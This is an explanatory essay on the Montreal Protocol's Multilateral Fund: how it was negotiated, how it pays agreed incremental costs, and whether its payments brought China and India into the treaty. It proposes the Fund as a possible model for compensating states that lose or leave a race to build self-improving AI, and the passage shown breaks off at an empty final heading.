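# The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund as a model for compensating the losers of an AI race

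## The 1987 ozone treaty and the countries that stayed out

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty under which states give up industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. This ozone shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the treaty in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. At a meeting in London in 1990, the parties agreed to add a Multilateral Fund (the Fund), through which industrial countries pay developing countries the extra cost of giving up the chemicals. Every member state of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

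China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first and joined after the rich countries had agreed to pay. Many accounts credit the Multilateral Fund with bringing them in. That makes it a possible model for how to treat states that lose, or agree to leave, a race to build self-improving AI. The comparison has to start with why China and India stayed out in 1987.

### The chemicals and the ozone layer

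Most of the ozone-depleting substances in use in the 1980s were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that are nontoxic and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and air conditioners, to blow insulating foam and to clean electronic parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on the signing, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. World output exceeded a million tons a year. Halons, a related group that contains bromine, filled hand-held fire extinguishers and the fixed fire-suppression systems that protected computer rooms, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

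CFCs were useful because they are stable, but this also means that nothing near the ground breaks them down. Over decades they drift up into the stratosphere, about 9 to 30 miles high, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom destroys a great many ozone molecules because it comes out of each reaction intact. The Los Angeles Times reported the rule of thumb of the day, that each 1% loss of ozone lets through 2% more ultraviolet and that each 1% of extra ultraviolet could mean as many as 30,000 more skin cancers in the United States alone. By then scientists had also found the Antarctic "hole", a 40% drop in ozone every spring over an area the size of the United States.

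Two properties of these gases shaped the politics. They mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne released in Shanghai does the same harm as a tonne released in Delaware, and every country shares in the protection whether or not it has paid for any. They also last so long that, according to F. Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who discovered the problem, depletion would worsen for 20 years even if all releases stopped at once. Small continuing emissions therefore matter a good deal. DeSombre cites Jerry Mahlman, an American government scientist, who estimated that a cheating rate of only 10% could keep CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling. He was referring to smuggling, but a large country that never joined could add far more than smuggling did.

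### The bargain of 1987

The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons. The treaty weights each chemical by the damage it does, from 0.6 to 1.0 for the CFCs and from 3 to 10 for the halons. A country's consumption is what it makes plus what it imports minus what it exports, with every tonne multiplied by that weight. Industrial countries had to hold this figure at its 1986 level and then cut it. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head, the "Article 5 countries", could delay these limits by ten years.

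| Measure | Industrial countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs | mid-1989, at the 1986 level | mid-1999, at the 1995–97 average or 0.3 kg per head, whichever is lower |
| CFCs down to 80% of that level | from July 1993 | from July 2003 |
| CFCs down to 50% of that level | from July 1998 | from July 2008 |
| Freeze on halons | 1992 | 2002 |

The United States had asked for a 95% cut. The treaty called for 50%, but it let industrial countries produce 10% above their limits, and later 15%, partly to supply Article 5 countries. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times that the real reduction would be about 35%.

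The terms for developing countries were even looser. Until the freeze, their only limit was 0.3 kilograms per person a year. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have consumed some 330,000 tonnes a year under that limit, close to a third of world production at the time. The delay also gave countries some reason to increase their consumption before 1995, because they would then enter the freeze at a higher level.

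The parties made very limited financial commitments. They agreed to "facilitate" access to safer substitutes, as well as subsidies, aid and credits for developing countries, and to cooperate in promoting technical assistance. The treaty did not specify how much money would be provided, who would pay it, or when. In May 1989 the European Economic Community, itself a party, declared that its financial contribution under the treaty could not exceed a small share of administrative costs.

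The treaty did penalize countries that stayed out, by restricting their trade in the controlled chemicals. Parties were to stop buying the chemicals from them. From 1993, developing countries inside the treaty could not sell to outsiders, and an industrial country that did so had to count those exports as its own consumption, which left less for its users at home. This was a serious threat to a country that imported its CFCs, and quite a few developing countries joined early. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office list of March 1990 shows Mexico as a signatory and Nigeria, Malaysia, Singapore and Tunisia as acceding later. Few of the early joiners used much of the chemicals, though. DeSombre counts only three major CFC users in the developing world that had joined by 1989, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela, and Mexico was the only developing country producing the chemicals that had signed at the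 outset.

### Why China and India refused

China took part in the Montreal conference convened by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and India sent only observers, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). Neither country signed. At a London conference in March 1989, China said it would sign only if there were an annex for the special needs of developing countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs*. Both countries were still outside the treaty in late June 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

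China and India's central demand was that industrial countries pay all the extra costs of the change, according to Pfluger (2010) in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, an account based largely on earlier studies. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs, so both governments believed that rich countries had caused the problem and, in fairness, should pay to end it.

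Both countries had also just put money into the industry. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four, and their citizens were beginning to buy refrigerators. Chinese leaders understood the danger but ranked growth above it. Pfluger quotes an official of China's environment agency who acknowledged that a ruined ozone layer would hurt the Chinese most, since they were a fifth of mankind, but said the pull of modernization was so strong that China would go on making the chemicals.

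Two problems worried India more than they worried China. Two-thirds of India's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and officials did not know how to find them, let alone move them to substitutes. Western firms also held the patents on the substitutes, so India might have to import replacements for chemicals it had learned to make itself. Indian critics called this "green imperialism". Money alone would not have met that objection, and India pressed for the technology as well.

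The ten-year delay did little for either country. It postponed the cost of replacing CFCs and perhaps reduced it, since new chemicals tend to get cheaper, but nobody in 1987 could say by how much. Du Pont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, told the Los Angeles Times that its alternatives were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

China and India's refusal carried weight because their CFC use was expected to grow, although in the late 1980s they still used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs. Forecasters reasoned that people buy refrigerators and cars as they get richer. Kohler, Haaga and Camm (1987), in *Projections of Consumption of Products Using Chlorofluorocarbons in Developing Countries*, a study for the RAND Corporation, fitted that relation statistically and projected each country's demand for the year 2000 from its population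 and income. Friends of the Earth, a campaigning group, estimated that China and India would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008 (cited in DeSombre). Pfluger cites a more alarming estimate that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 baseline even if all four kept to the treaty's rules.

The two forecasts depend on their assumed growth rates and do not obviously agree, but the arithmetic shows why negotiators worried. If industrial countries consumed 88% of the total, halving their use would cut the total by 44%, while growth on the scale of the second forecast would add about 100%. The world would have ended up using more than when it started, after the industrial countries had borne the whole cost of their cuts. China and India together held some 35% of the world's population, so no treaty could protect the ozone layer for long without them.

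The threat was also easy to believe, because China and India only had to continue what they were already doing and wanted to do anyway. A state that threatens to harm itself unless somebody pays it may well be bluffing.

### What a side payment has to do

A side payment is money or technology given to a state so that joining an agreement leaves it better off than staying out. The second half of that definition sets the test. Let *c* be what it costs the state to comply, *b* what the state itself gains by joining, and *p* the payment. The state joins if

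*p* + *b* > *c*.

If a country's participation is worth *v* to the payers, they will pay no more than *v* for it. A bargain is possible whenever *v* is larger than *c* − *b*, the shortfall the payment has to cover.

In the ozone case, there was plenty of room for a deal. Replacing one group of chemicals with another was a modest expense for a national economy, while the industrial countries stood to lose the whole benefit of their own cuts if China and India kept growing. Pfluger, following the economist Scott Barrett, emphasizes this asymmetry because side payments can achieve a lot when one side cares about the outcome far more than the other. When both sides want the same thing equally badly, they have much less to trade.

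The comparison is with staying out *once the treaty exists*. A state can join, end up poorer than it was before anyone thought of a treaty, and still have chosen correctly, because trade restrictions have made staying out worse. In the formula, *b* includes the trade that a state keeps by joining, so harsher restrictions raise *b* and lower the payment needed. This makes it hard to tell afterwards how much of China's and India's decision was due to the money.

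### The question about AI

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be first to build AI that can greatly speed up its own improvement. Much of the work of improving AI is writing code, running experiments and judging the results, and AI systems can do a growing part of it. If they come to do most of it, each generation could help build the next faster, and a lead of a few months could widen into a gap that nobody else can close. People dispute how far and how fast this would go, but a government can fear being left behind without being sure that it will happen.

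A government with that fear has a reason to rush, for instance by cutting short the tests that would show whether a system is safe. Suppose a state values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and rushing raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. That gain is worth 10, so the state will rush if the expected loss from the added danger of an accident is 5. Now suppose the likely winner has promised the losers a share of the gains, which raises the value of losing to 60. The gap between winning and losing shrinks to 40, so the same ten points are worth only 4. This is less than the expected loss of 5, and the state does better to take its time.

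The same reasoning applies to cheating on an agreement to stop. A state that secretly continues its project keeps some chance of winning, but that chance is worth less the better the losers live. Ending the payments if inspectors find the project adds a penalty. This assumes that the state believes the promise of payment and that money or services can raise the value of losing from 0 to anything like 60, and neither assumption is obviously true.

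Nor are all losers alike. A payment would have to do a different job for each of three kinds of recipient.

Most states never competed in the AI race. They have no leading AI developers and no real chance of winning, so paying them would not prevent any rushing. Their cooperation can still matter, because they may have electricity, minerals or data centre sites that a cheater would want. They resemble the countries that imported CFCs but made none.

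Countries trailing in the AI race have laboratories, chips and trained people. If they agreed to stop, they would give up an industry and a small chance of coming first. The closest parallel is China and India in 1989, which together had sixteen factories making ozone-depleting chemicals and a small share of world consumption, but planned to expand greatly.

To stop, a near-equal rival would have to give up something close to an even chance of winning, and the state asking it to stop would be its main opponent. The Fund offers no precedent for paying such a state, since only Article 5 countries can draw on it. The closest thing in the 1987 treaty is a concession to the Soviet Union, an industrial power that was then building new CFC plants. The other parties let it finish the plants but gave it no money.

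## How the Fund was agreed and how it pays

### From the demand for a fund to the London meeting

China and India took their demand for payment to the London conference of March 1989, attended by delegates from 124 nations. There they challenged industrial countries to set up a fund for the switch to more expensive chemicals, according to a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. David Young, trade secretary in the British government hosting the conference, had written to the environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, a few days earlier to urge caution about aid for CFC projects. The minute is listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2016), a catalogue of declassified government papers. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was more optimistic. In an interview given during the conference and put online by the foundation, she counted China among fourteen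 countries that meant to sign the Protocol.

The parties to the treaty held their first meeting in Helsinki two months later. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund for protecting the ozone layer, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, put forward his own plan, which developing countries supported. Industrial countries including Britain and the United States rejected it, saying they preferred to use existing aid arrangements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *International Climate Fund to Save Ozone Gets Lukewarm Reception*. The delegates set up a working group instead.

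Much of the argument over the next year was about whether the money would be new. Developing countries wanted it to come on top of existing aid. If a donor paid for a refrigerator factory by cutting what it gave for schools, the country that received both would have gained nothing. The working group accepted this principle early in 1990, but at its session in Geneva in May one delegation wanted the World Bank to use its existing resources instead, with donors adding more only if they chose to. UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990) does not name the delegation, though its position was close to the one that Britain and the United States had taken in Helsinki. Every other delegation that spoke on the issue supported new money, and the developing countries expressed their "deep dismay". The World Bank's representative also objected, saying that the Bank could take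 responsibility for the programme's success only if the funding was additional.

The parties also disagreed about how to divide the cost. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), dated a month before the parties' London meeting, offered two formulas. One was the United Nations scale of assessments, which governments already used to divide the UN's costs. The other was each country's consumption of the chemicals in 1986, so the heaviest consumers would have paid the most. The draft left the total budget blank.

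### The fear of a precedent

Ministers met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990. Tolba told them that there could be no meaningful Protocol without full agreement on incentives for the newly industrializing nations still outside it. By then the donors worried mainly that they might have to pay for other environmental treaties next. Governments were preparing a treaty on climate change, and Thatcher called for one by 1992 in her opening speech. Fossil fuels matter far more to an economy than CFCs do, so a rule that rich countries pay the full extra cost of environmental treaties could become very expensive.

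According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the representative of "a major potential contributor" said his country would agree to the programme if it created no new bureaucracy and used three existing bodies: UNEP, the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). He added that nobody should treat it as a precedent for other negotiations, "where conditions might well be different". The report does not identify him, but he may well have been American, since the United States was to be the largest payer.

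The parties addressed this concern in two places in the treaty text (UNEP, *The London Amendment (1990)*, 1990). Under Article 10, the financial mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. The preamble adds reasons for treating ozone as a special case: the amount of money needed is predictable, the money can be expected to make a substantial difference, and science has established the problem. A donor could therefore pay for ozone and later refuse to pay for another problem because it didn't meet one of these conditions. Anyone who proposes the Fund as a model for a different problem has to show that the problem meets them all.

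In June 1990 the parties knew that the total cost would be modest relative to national budgets, but they did not know how large it would be. Brazil, China, Egypt and India were still working out what the change would cost them. In May the working group's chairman had said that the country studies were too preliminary to add much to the estimate, and the group then put off its discussion of the total.

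The parties also had to decide what would happen if the money failed to arrive. Tolba's May draft would have made developing countries' *obligation* to comply subject to financial help and technology transfer. Under the final text, their *capacity* to comply depends on this help, so the obligation stands even if the help falls short. But a developing country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet its limits, because the money or technology fell short, may report this to the other parties. They may not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case.

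At the close of the meeting, India's representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, that the new text met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative promised to do the same. Three days later Bryan Gould, speaking for the opposition in the House of Commons, welcomed the fact that both countries "have been brought within the Montreal protocol", according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. Neither country had yet joined, and China did not ratify the amended treaty until June 1991.

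### The first budget

The parties gave the Fund $160 million for its first three years, 1991 to 1993, and agreed that they could raise this by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The clause does not name China or India, but Kelly (2004) reports in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, that both countries made their ratification conditional on a commitment to increase the budget from $160 million to $240 million. Together, these conditions formed a bargain in which the parties promised in advance an extra $80 million, a third of the full budget, that they would owe only if the countries they wanted joined.

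Britain's offer had the same structure. Thatcher said that Britain would contribute at least $9 million over the three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Britain's assessed share was 5.72%, or $9.2 million of the smaller budget and $13.7 million of the larger one, so her lower figure roughly matched the formula and her upper figure slightly exceeded it. The government confirmed the figure of up to $15 million in the House of Lords two weeks later (Hansard, 1990).

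The parties chose the United Nations scale over the one based on consumption, and capped any single country's share at 25%. The cap applied to the United States, which pledged $13.3 million a year, or about five cents per American. Japan pledged $7.1 million, the Soviet Union $6.3 million and West Germany $5.1 million. A few developing countries also had to pay because they did not qualify for Article 5 treatment. Singapore owed about $69,000 a year and Malta about $6,000. The European Economic Community said it could not contribute, so the other payers' shares rose slightly.

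One group of observers at the meeting doubted that this would be enough, and another told the delegates that wealthy countries could raise much more if they were serious. But this was only a three-year budget, so it did not have to cover the whole phase-out.

### What counts as an agreed incremental cost

UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which set up the interim Fund, requires payments to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries. These are the extra costs, accepted under the Fund's rules, of meeting a country's treaty duties compared with carrying on as before. For example, a company that was already going to build a refrigerator plant can't claim for the walls and roof, only for the extra cost of a plant that doesn't use CFCs.

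The parties attached a list of eligible costs to the decision, grouped by the stage at which they arise. Companies that make the chemicals can claim for converting a plant, closing it early or building new capacity to replace what they have lost. The cost of importing substitutes is also eligible. Manufacturers that use the chemicals can claim for new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, research and more expensive raw materials. At the end-use stage, the Fund can pay for replacing equipment before it wears out and for collecting and recycling the old chemicals.

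Several rules limit how much applicants can claim. They have to choose the most cost-effective option and must not count an item twice. The Fund deducts any savings and covers higher running costs only for a transition period. The Executive Committee, which runs the Fund, can also set cut-off dates for compensating plants that close early. Without a cut-off date, a company could build a new CFC factory and then profit by asking for money to shut it.

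Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year with CFCs and wants to switch to a substitute, and the committee has set the transition period at two years. These figures are invented.

| Item (all figures invented) | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $800,000 |
| Retraining staff | $50,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, $150,000 a year for two years | $300,000 |
| Savings on materials, $40,000 a year for two years | −$80,000 |
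| **Grant** | **$1,070,000** |

The grant is meant to leave the factory no better or worse off financially. Kelly notes that the method assumes a conversion doesn't change the firm's costs or prices. A country gains from joining if *p* + *b* > *c*, so when the payment *p* equals the cost *c*, it gains as long as its own benefit *b* is above zero. A country that wants the ozone layer protected and wants to keep its export markets easily meets that condition.

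But *p* is the *agreed* cost, which can be lower than the true cost. From the third year on, the factory in the example still spends $110,000 a year more than it did with CFCs. The Fund does not cover this, so the owner or the customers must pay it unless the new chemicals become cheaper. Limiting payment to agreed costs protected donors from open-ended claims and left developing countries to argue over what belonged on the list. They sometimes succeeded. Kelly reports that the committee later began paying to strengthen the government offices that handle ozone policy, which the parties had not included in 1990.

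### A project from plan to payment

Before the factory can get money from the Fund, its government has to draw up a country programme, usually with help from one of the agencies that carry out the Fund's work. This plan covers how much of each chemical the country makes and uses, which industries use it, what the alternatives cost and how fast the country could change over. It also sets out the laws and regulations the government will use. According to Zhao and Ortolano, China's environment agency began drafting its programme in 1991, a commission of the State Council (China's cabinet) sent the draft back for revision, and the State Council approved the final version in January 1993. The Executive Committee approved it two months later. Kelly reports that reviewers in 1993 and 1995 found that some governments had little commitment to their early programmes, and that this later delayed projects.

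An implementing agency then prepares the project. Its staff look for a suitable factory, plan its conversion with the owner and calculate the incremental cost. The recipient government must consent before any money is paid. The World Bank, UNDP and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) handle most of the investment in factories, while UNEP does more of the training and information work and acts as the Fund's treasurer. The World Bank has tended to choose large factories in large countries, where one conversion removes a lot of CFCs. This left many small workshops for later.

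The proposal next goes to the Fund's Secretariat in Montreal, a small technical office that checks it against the rules. The Secretariat's 1991 budget, approved by the parties, provided for three engineers, two economists and two environmental scientists. The staff can question whether the factory needs the most expensive machine, or whether the agency has left out a saving. They also compare the size of the grant with the amount of CFC use it would end. If the factory in the example used 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, its grant would come to $10.70 for each kilogram of annual use eliminated. The committee has set a cost-effectiveness threshold for each industry, which discourages agencies from proposing very expensive conversions.

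Under the 1990 rules, the Executive Committee had to approve any project with agreed incremental costs above $500,000. Agencies could decide on smaller projects, and countries that disagreed with a decision could complain to the committee. By 2004, according to Kelly, the committee was approving all activities, including training and the preparation of country programmes.

After the committee approves a grant, the money goes to the agency, which pays it out as the work proceeds. The World Bank keeps its share in a separate trust fund and passes it on under grant agreements with the recipient countries. The Fund is not allowed to commit money it has not received, so late contributions from donors delay new projects.

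In the early years most grants went to one factory at a time. Each converted factory stopped using CFCs, but nothing in the grant prevented another factory from opening and using them. China's economy was growing at about 12% a year in the first half of the 1990s, and the country missed the targets it had set itself for 1996 even though the Fund was paying for conversions.

The Secretariat introduced a different method in 1995, which Zhao and Ortolano call the sector approach. A government submits a plan for an entire industry, with yearly limits, and receives the money in annual instalments as long as it meets the limits. China first used this method for halons in 1998. Under a larger agreement of the same kind, the committee awarded China $150 million over eleven years to close down its CFC production and eliminate 45,000 tonnes, or roughly $3.30 per kilogram. India's equivalent was $82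 million for just over 22,000 tonnes, or roughly $3.70 per kilogram.

Factory grants paid for new machines in the hope that national consumption would fall. Under sector agreements, the Fund instead paid in instalments for actual cuts in consumption, and a government that stopped cutting risked losing the remaining money. Since 2001 the committee has encouraged other countries to work this way as well.

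### Fourteen seats and two majorities

The Executive Committee has fourteen members, seven from Article 5 countries and seven from the other parties. Each group picks its own members. The first committee included Brazil, Mexico and Ghana from the Article 5 group and the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union from the other. The chair alternates between the two groups every year.

Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group. With all fourteen voting, that means ten votes, at least four of which must come from each group. A proposal backed by all seven donor members and three developing countries would therefore fail despite having ten votes. Any four members from the same group can block a proposal, and so can any five members together.

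This was an unusual amount of power for countries receiving the money. At the World Bank, votes depend largely on how much capital a government has put in. The United States paid a quarter of the Fund's budget but had one vote on its committee, the same as Ghana, which paid nothing. During the London meeting, William Reilly, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, based a demand on the 25% his country would pay, and Stephen Yong of Malaysia replied that developing nations would not accept "environmental colonialism in whatever form it may appear", according to the Los Angeles Times.

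The parties made a similar change to the treaty's own voting rules. The 1987 rules required any vote to tighten the limits on the chemicals to have the support of countries with at least half of the parties' total consumption, which in practice gave the industrial countries control. The London Amendment replaced this requirement with separate majorities of Article 5 countries and of the others. If China and India had joined in 1987, the rich countries could have tightened the limits over their objections. After London, developing countries could block such a change if they voted together.

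Kelly found that the Fund's equally balanced committee neither deadlocked nor approved every request from its members' friends. Its members worked by consensus, and their guidelines and project reviews kept the Fund from paying ineligible costs, which left more money for other projects. Kelly was writing for the World Bank, one of the agencies that carried out the projects, so the finding is not fully independent. It is more believable, though, because an agency has little reason to praise a strict committee that cuts its proposals.

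### What the Fund has spent

By June 2026 the committee had approved about $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The average grant was about $425,000. Recipients and agencies had completed 86% of the projects. Donors had pledged $5.1 billion up to 2025, and $3.9 billion had been delivered.

This total covers more than ending CFC use in developing countries. Governments have added many more chemicals to the treaty since 1990, and the Fund now also helps countries cut down on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. When Kelly wrote in 2004, the work on CFCs was well advanced and the committee had approved $1.48 billion for about 4,300 projects.

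The money has gone mostly to countries that used a lot of the chemicals. Many recipients are small or poor countries with little industry to convert, but those the Fund classes as low-volume consumers have received about $350 million, or 8% of the total. China had been allocated over $450 million by 2004. Kelly puts this at 50 to 60% of the Fund's committed resources, but it is closer to 30% of the $1.48 billion total she gives.

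## The view that payments brought China and India in

China and India refused to join the 1987 treaty, which gave them extra time to comply, but joined once it was amended to offer them money as well. The simplest explanation is that the money persuaded them. This fits the theory in Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) that a treaty has to make it worthwhile for each country to change its behavior. Susan Sell's 1996 article on bargaining between rich and poor countries traces how China pressed rich countries to pay the full cost and provide the substitutes "free of charge". Pfluger draws on both works and concludes that side payments were the dominant factor for both countries.

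### A payment that suits both sides

A simple example with invented numbers shows the logic. If a poor country gives up CFCs, a rich country gains 100. The poor country gains only 10 and has to spend 15, a net loss of 5, so it refuses. The rich country can change the result by offering to pay.

| Payment | Poor country's net gain | Rich country's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the poor country refuses | 0 | 0 |
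| 5 | 0 | 95 |
| 15 | 10 | 85 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 95 | 0 |

Any payment between 5 and 100 leaves both countries better off than they would be without a deal. The phase-out produces a net gain of 95, and the payment only determines how the countries share it.

The Fund's rule of covering the extra cost of compliance corresponds to a payment of 15, near the bottom of the range. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic paper on the treaty, argues that developing countries had a fairly strong bargaining position over side payments and failed to exploit it. Some Indians criticised Maneka Gandhi, the environment minister who had helped to win the money, for not getting more, according to Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*. Tieszen cites early estimates that China would need $1.4 billion in aid and India almost $2 billion. The first budget, even at its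 full $240 million, was about 7% of the two countries' combined needs, though it covered only three years and had to serve every other developing country as well.

The bargain is easy in this example because the rich country's gain is much larger than the shortfall it has to cover. Suppose instead that the rich country gains 10, the same as the poor one. The range of possible payments shrinks to between 5 and 10. A deal is still possible in principle, but small problems can prevent it. If the rich country has to pay in advance and thinks there is only an even chance that the poor one will really stop, the phase-out is worth 5 to the rich country, so it has no reason to pay more than that. The talks also fail if the poor country exaggerates its costs and insists on 20. A rich country that stands to gain 100 could still accept a deal with both problems, since an even chance of 100 is worth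 50 and the inflated demand is only 20.

A large difference in stakes also determines who pays. Tieszen notes that many industrial countries had started replacing CFCs before they signed the treaty, so they could not credibly threaten to keep using them unless they were paid to stop. If two countries had equal stakes, each could hold out for money from the other.

The real stakes in 1990 were lopsided in the same way. Talbot's 1992 law journal comment, *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, cites an estimate that world CFC use would triple if the developing countries outside the treaty came to consume as much per person as rich ones. Switching to a substitute, meanwhile, was expected to raise the price of a minor industrial input sixfold, from the 50 cents a pound that the refrigerant CFC-11 cost in 1987 to $3 in 1994.

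The source of this asymmetry is less obvious, because ozone depletion harms every country, as Barrett himself says in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). Pfluger attributes the asymmetry to China and India putting growth first.

In Barrett's 2009 account, payments ensure that a poor country loses nothing by joining, while the threat of lost trade makes it worse off if it stays out. He does not claim that payments were enough by themselves. The defensible version of the payments view is therefore that China and India would not have joined without the money, even if they also had other reasons.

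### China saw an opportunity

China had been opening its economy since the late 1970s, and its refrigerator makers earned substantial revenue abroad. The government hoped that joining the Protocol would bring them the new chemicals and technical help they needed to stay competitive. The government was on good terms with these firms and understood what switching chemicals would require of them. Firms in other industries, such as foam, were smaller, sold mainly to Chinese customers, and had little to gain from pleasing foreign ones.

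China's environment agency had its own reasons to favor the treaty. It was short of money and had less influence than other ministries, and administering the Fund's projects would bring it trained staff and some authority over industry. Chinese scientists had also been urging the country to take part for years. Largely because of them, China sent observers to a UNEP working group on ozone in 1986, before the treaty existed. Pfluger adds that China gained prestige by leading the negotiations over the money, which helped it in later environmental talks.

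Many groups in China favored the treaty, but the country's ministries had agreed not to sign until it provided financial and technical aid, according to a passage that Tieszen quotes from Zhao and Ortolano, who call the Fund China's "dominant incentive". That condition is compatible with the groups' support, since the agency wanted the treaty partly because of the money it would administer, and industry could accept it more easily if somebody else bought the new machines.

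### India saw a cost it had not caused

India started to liberalize its economy about a decade after China, and its firms that used CFCs exported little. Many were small and barely profitable, and their owners feared that changing chemicals would bankrupt them. The Ministry of Environment and Forests was new, like its Chinese counterpart, but it expected a phase-out to bring expense and unpopularity rather than prestige. Indian environmental scientists preferred to spend their limited funds on domestic pollution and leave the ozone layer to the rich countries.

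Most Indians took no interest in the ozone layer, and the government usually settled such matters privately with the parties concerned, so it faced little public pressure to join the protocol. But a small, vocal group that watched for domination by rich countries did put pressure on the government. One of these critics accused rich countries of shifting the blame from manufacturers such as Du Pont to millions of poor people in India who used CFCs. This group, and officials who feared dependence on foreign chemicals, were suspicious of accepting the money at all.

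A payment could therefore lose the Indian government support at home even if it covered the government's expenses. Pfluger thinks the terms of the Fund reduced this risk. The parties had recognized that developing countries deserved compensation for a problem they did not start, and gave them a vote on how to spend the money, so a minister could say the money was owed to India.

India is a harder test of the payments view than China. Hardly anyone in India wanted the treaty for its own sake, yet India joined. Pfluger attributes this to the combination of payments, promised technology and threatened sanctions, which he says outweighed everything else. But he infers their weight mainly from India's ratification, which cannot show how much each contributed. His evidence explains India's hesitation better than its decision to join.

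### What the accession dates show

Sources differ on when the two countries joined. According to Pfluger, China signed in June 1990 and India a day later, which makes their decisions look like an immediate response to the deal in London. The official dates are later. A country that did not sign a treaty at the outset joins by depositing an instrument of accession with the United Nations. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) lists the dates for every party, and the United Nations' *C.N.218.1992.TREATIES-3/4/8 (Depositary Notification)* (1992) confirms India's date.

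| Country | Joined the Montreal Protocol | Accepted the London Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 31 March 1988 | 11 October 1991 |
| Brazil | 19 March 1990 | 1 October 1992 |
| China | 14 June 1991 | 14 June 1991 |
| India | 19 June 1992 | 19 June 1992 |
| Indonesia | 26 June 1992 | 26 June 1992 |

China took almost a year to join after the London meeting, and India almost two. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) suggests a possible reason for the delay. An unnamed country outside the treaty pointed out that the financial arrangement was temporary, covering only 1991 to 1993, and that agreement on technology transfer was not assured. The country promised only to consider joining.

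China joined on the promise of funding, as the Fund had received just $12.7 million by then, according to UNEP's *Report of the Third Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). Tolba told that meeting, held the week after China's accession, that the three-year budget would now have to rise from $160 million to $200 million. The $40 million increase was half of what the parties had held back for newcomers. China's delegate said that the amendment had tightened the controls and provided financial support, and that China had declared its intention to join against that background.

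When China and India joined the Protocol, each accepted the London Amendment the same day, so neither was ever bound by the treaty without the Fund. The amended treaty was also stricter than the one they had refused. It required industrial countries to end CFC use by 2000 instead of cutting it by 50%, and gave developing countries ten more years to do the same. Both countries accepted these stricter terms once the treaty included money, which is the best evidence the dates provide for the payments view.

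China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to pay, but this timing does not prove that the payments were decisive. Developing countries also gained stronger voting rights and a firmer promise of technology in London, and by 1992 the chemical companies had had several more years to work on substitutes.

For developing countries in general, the dates of joining are evidence against the payments view. If most of them had been waiting for money, many should have joined soon after the London meeting. According to UNEP's list, 11 countries joined in the year after the meeting and 19 in the year before. Thirteen of those 19 joined in the second half of 1989, shortly after Britain and the United States rejected a new fund in Helsinki. Brazil and a few others that joined in early 1990 may have expected the money, since the working group had by then accepted the principle of new funding.

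The count of 11 is slightly too low. UNEP's list omits Yugoslavia, which attended the London meeting as a non-party and the next one as a party, but had ceased to exist by the time the list was compiled. Czechoslovakia may be another omission. The outgoing president of the parties told the June 1991 meeting that 17 countries had joined since London. The list does not support that figure, which is still below 19.

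Nine more countries, including India and Indonesia, joined in the second year after London, and more than 40 joined in the third. By the third year the Fund was approving projects, but trade rules were also due to take effect in January 1993, so either could explain the surge.

The slow start does not undermine Barrett's argument, because most of the countries that joined early used few CFCs and, unlike China and India, did not need a payment to make joining worthwhile.

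### Whether they would have joined anyway

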